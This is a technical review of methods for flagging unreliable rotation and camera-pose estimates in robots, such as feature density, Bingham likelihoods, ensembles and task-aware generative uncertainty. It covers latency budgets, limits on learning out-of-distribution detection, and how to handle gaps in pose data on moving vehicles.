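No study seems to compare dispersion thresholding, a Bingham likelihood and an ensemble on the same rotation task under changed conditions. The nearest evidence is for a single angle of rotation and for camera poses.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) compared ten methods in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* One task was to estimate the yaw, between 0° and 90°, of rendered chairs. In one version, the training images contained no yaw between 30° and 60°, so about a third of the test chairs faced unfamiliar directions. Each method returned an interval meant to contain the true yaw 90% of the time. All the methods achieved this when the training images covered the full range.

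Some versions also rejected images. One used the variance predicted by a network trained with a Gaussian likelihood, and another used the disagreement among five such networks. A third used feature density, which needs only one pass through the network. This method fits a mixture of Gaussians to the 512 features that the network computes for each training image, then rejects new images whose features are improbable under that mixture.

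| Method, tested with the gap | Kept | True yaw in interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal intervals, no rejection | 100% | 66% |
| One Gaussian network, no rejection | 100% | 69% |
| Same, rejecting by predicted variance | 98% | 69% |
| Same, rejecting by feature density | 65% | 91% |
| Five Gaussian networks, no rejection | 100% | 73% |
| Same, rejecting by disagreement | 77% | 79% |

The kept fractions differ, so the last column alone is not enough to rank the scores. But Gustafsson and colleagues set every threshold to keep 95% of familiar validation images, so the false alarm rates are similar. In the test without the gap, feature density kept 97% of the chairs. If it kept the same share of the familiar chairs here and rejected all the others, it would keep 65% in total, which matches the observed share. The same arithmetic suggests that ensemble disagreement kept about 40% of the unfamiliar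 chairs, and that the true yaw lay outside the interval for roughly 70% of those. Predicted variance kept nearly all the unfamiliar chairs.

This is good evidence for a single-pass familiarity score, with some reservations. The intervals were only one or two degrees long on average, so an estimate whose interval missed the true yaw might still be accurate enough for a robot. The score also did much worse on real images. When the networks estimated volume from ultrasound images of hearts, rejecting 29% of the images by feature density raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. Gustafsson and colleagues do not know why the rendered images were so much easier, but suggest that real images may need a better model of density.

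For full camera poses, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* compares four scores using the same network design and training setup. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the error, averaged over 18 scenes.

| Score | Position | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout inside the network, 100 passes | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Dropout of image pixels, 100 passes | 0.31 | 0.37 |
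| Similarity to training images and poses, one pass | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood from a generative pose model | 0.45 | 0.35 |

One-pass similarity beat both ordinary dropout and pixel dropout for position, but pixel dropout was slightly better for rotation. Results varied greatly between scenes. At King's College, where ordinary dropout did best, the generative model's correlation with the rotation error was −0.17. The comparison did not include an ensemble.

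Rank correlation also falls when a method's uncertainty does not distinguish an error of 60 metres from one of 90, although a monitor only needs to reject both. On the hardest test, the generative model's uncertainty stopped rising once position errors were very large. Leaving out errors above 50 metres raised its correlations from 0.62 to 0.75 for position and from 0.52 to 0.67 for rotation.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of one pass through a network with several. They studied VGGT, a large network that estimates camera poses from a set of images, and added a small head that predicts whether each relative pose is reliable. The head's inputs include the overlap between the two views and how much VGGT revised its pose estimate during the pass. They trained the head on how much each pose changed when VGGT received the same images in six different orders,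 because unreliable poses changed more than reliable ones.

On outdoor scenes with extreme changes of viewpoint, the head had an AUSE of 0.20, compared with 0.32 for VGGT's own confidence. An ensemble of five also had 0.20 and dropout had 0.195, but both needed about five passes. The six reorderings did best, at 0.16. A head trained only on indoor scenes still reached about 0.21 outdoors. However, when the researchers attached a VGGT-trained head to two other pose networks, it ranked errors much worse than those networks' own confidence did. The error measure was the larger of the rotation error and the error in the direction of movement, so the study didn't test how well the methods rank rotation errors alone.

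Results from other tasks are mixed. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) finds that heads added to a robot policy rank tasks by failure rate about as well as disagreement between two policies. In *probly* (2026), a single ordinary image classifier was highly competitive at deciding which answers to withhold. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) describes an earlier regression benchmark that did not conclusively rank dropout, ensembles and Bayesian models.

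### What fits between two frames

A 30-frame-per-second camera delivers an image every 33.3 milliseconds. Suppose a pose network takes 12 milliseconds per pass, and passes run one after another on the same processor.

| Monitor | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Score from the existing output | About 12 ms |
| Added likelihood head, 4–16% more computation | 12.5 to 13.9 ms |
| Two networks | 24 ms |
| Five networks | 60 ms |
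| Dropout with 40 full passes | 480 ms |

Two networks can run between frames, leaving 9 milliseconds for other software, but three cannot. With five, the system can check only every second image, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 90 cm before each check is complete. The car could act on the first network's pose after 12 milliseconds, but the monitor might reject that estimate a moment later. More processors could run the networks in parallel, but they would add weight, use more power and cost more. Restricting dropout to the final layers, as Kendall and Cipolla did, would avoid most of the delay.

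### When single-pass rejection is preferable

A single-pass familiarity score is the better choice when a robot has to screen every frame for unfamiliar conditions and has no time for several passes. The chair results suggest that such a score can detect unfamiliar images better than predicted variance or a small ensemble can, and the VGGT results suggest that one pass can rank errors at least as well as five. The score has no fixed scale, so the engineer still has to choose the threshold using runs like those the robot will make.

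These results support single-pass scores in general more than dispersion thresholding, which the published test compared with only one other monitor, an auto-encoder. Feature density has stronger comparative evidence and works with any rotation output, but it needs a stored model of the training features. If a network already outputs A, an engineer can record A's eigenvalues with almost no extra computation and compare the dispersion and feature-density scores on the same drives.

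A learned likelihood is better when the robot needs an error estimate in degrees or metres, for example to weigh a pose against its motion sensors. It is also better for objects that look the same from several sides, though these may need a mixture of Bingham distributions, which *SE(3)-PoseFlow* (2025) notes can collapse onto fewer peaks. The predicted width is unreliable on unfamiliar images, as Quentin and Goehring also warn, so a likelihood needs a familiarity score beside it. The same pass can produce both, so there is seldom a reason to choose only one.

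Ensembles suit robots that can wait, such as a tabletop arm that can take an extra tenth of a second before it grasps. Disagreement among the ensemble's members also helps the arm choose a better viewpoint. For faster robots, engineers can distil the ensemble into a one-pass head, much as the six reorderings were used to train the head for VGGT.

### What no detector can learn

All familiarity scores face a problem that better engineering cannot remove, because the detector trains only on familiar images but must separate them from unfamiliar images that nobody has collected. Theorists call detection learnable for a class of problems if some algorithm, given enough familiar samples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate on every problem in the class. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that detection is not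 learnable if the class includes every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, though their theorems are about classifiers.

Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images is an obstacle to detection, but Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can remain unlearnable even when no image could be both. They ignore class labels, so the result applies equally to images used for pose estimation.

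Suppose a single number, the density of fog, described each image. Any number of training images leaves gaps between the densities they cover, and densities in those gaps could be unfamiliar. If familiar and unfamiliar densities always differ by more than 0.05, a detector can accept every density within 0.05 of a training image and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training images fill the familiar range. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is learnable when there is a margin of this kind, or when the distributions are sufficiently smooth and do not overlap.

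Real fog thickens gradually, so no such margin separates acceptable fog from fog that is too thick. Covering the familiar range can also take billions of training images, for example if ten numbers describe each image and the margin is a tenth of the familiar range in each.

These worst-case results do not imply that a detector will fail in snow or glare. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. So a detector that works in snow and glare may still fail in untested conditions.

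### Unfamiliar but harmless

Even a perfect familiarity detector would raise a false alarm in the repainted corridor and stop the drone. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a method meant to avoid such false alarms for a small robot car that predicts collisions from camera images. The method works on individual images, whereas the detector of Farid and colleagues needs completed runs.

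The method compresses the new image into a short code, draws several variations of the code, and converts each one back into an image. The converter learned only from training images, so the results look familiar. A corridor with a strange ceiling becomes several corridors with ordinary ceilings and the same walls, and the predicted time to collision hardly changes. An unfamiliar traffic cone may turn into different things in different versions, so the predictions spread out. The car asks for help when

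μ − βσ < 2 seconds

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted times, and β sets the caution. With a mean of 5 seconds, a standard deviation of 2 and β = 2, the result is 1 second and the car asks for help.

The researchers trained the system in one building and tested it on 29,138 recorded movements from another. They compared the methods when each ran without human help for the same share of the time, the fair comparison described earlier. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted.

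| Method | 50% autonomous | 80% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image density alone | 23.6 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| One network | 85.3 | 64.9 | 50.7 |
| One network, redrawn images | 87.5 | 66.8 | 50.8 |
| Dropout | 82.0 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Dropout, redrawn images | 88.9 | 70.9 | 56.6 |
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble, redrawn images | 91.4 | 76.6 | 64.0 |

Image density was worse than chance at choosing when the car should ask for help. It averted 8.8% of crashes, whereas asking at random 20% of the time would avert roughly 20%. The most unusual images were evidently less dangerous than average.

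Redrawing the images helped at 50% and 80% autonomy, but at 90% it made almost no difference or, with the ensemble, slightly reduced the result. Using an ensemble instead of one network made a much larger difference, averting 14.5 percentage points more crashes at 90%. This is a good reason to use an ensemble where time allows, although the evidence comes from collision prediction, which is a different task from pose estimation.

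McAllister and colleagues assume that human help always prevents the crash. They also acknowledge that the network that produces the code may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images. If the network converted a cone into empty floor every time, the predictions would agree and the car would drive on.

### When the vehicle cannot stop

When a moving vehicle rejects a pose, other sensors have to fill the gap. Suppose a drone has only its motion sensors during the gap, and its last accepted orientation had a tilt error of 1°. Its software then counts part of gravity as a sideways acceleration of 0.17 metres per second squared. If the tilt error stays constant, the position error grows with the square of time, reaching 0.1 mm after one frame, 9 cm after a second and 8.6 metres after ten seconds.

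How much harm another rejection does therefore depends on how long the gap has lasted. A pose with an error of half a metre is worth rejecting after one missed frame, but after five seconds it would be more accurate than the drone's own reckoning, which would be off by about 2 metres. A fixed threshold does not account for this. A navigation filter handles it better if each pose comes with a trustworthy variance, because the filter gives new measurements more weight as its uncertainty grows. A familiarity score alone does not provide that variance. Relaxing the threshold as the gap lengthens would be risky, since an unfamiliar image can produce an error of any size.

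A vehicle that cannot stop also needs a fallback destination chosen before its estimates fail, so Sinha and colleagues had their simulated drone plan a landing before it crossed the road. Rejecting an input is a small problem for an aircraft at 300 metres, where it can climb away and try again, but a much bigger one just before touchdown.

The fraction of frames a monitor keeps does not show how long the gaps last. At 30 frames a second, a monitor that rejects 5% of frames might drop every twentieth frame or 90 consecutive frames once a minute. In the drone example, the position error reaches 0.1 mm in the single-frame gaps and 77 cm in the three-second gap. Long gaps are more realistic because fog, glare and a dirty lens affect many frames in a row.

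Correlation also weakens the usual remedy for false alarms, which is to react only after several alarms in a row. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of frames and the robot waits for three in a row. If the alarms were independent, the chance of false alarms on any given three frames would be about 0.01%. If the same patch of sunlight causes all three, the rule barely helps, and it still delays the response to real failures by two frames. A filter also underestimates its uncertainty if it treats a run of measurements with similar errors as independent.

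A robot's own mistakes can prolong a failure. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a small physical car under darkness, image blur, biased steering and delayed processing. The steering and timing faults did not alter the camera, but they pushed the car off its usual path until its images became unfamiliar. An auto-encoder's reconstruction error, averaged over recent frames to suppress brief noise, therefore detected most of these faults too. A wrong pose estimate could likewise steer a robot towards views it has never seen, where its next estimates may be worse. A familiarity monitor may then raise an alarm, but the robot will already be off course.
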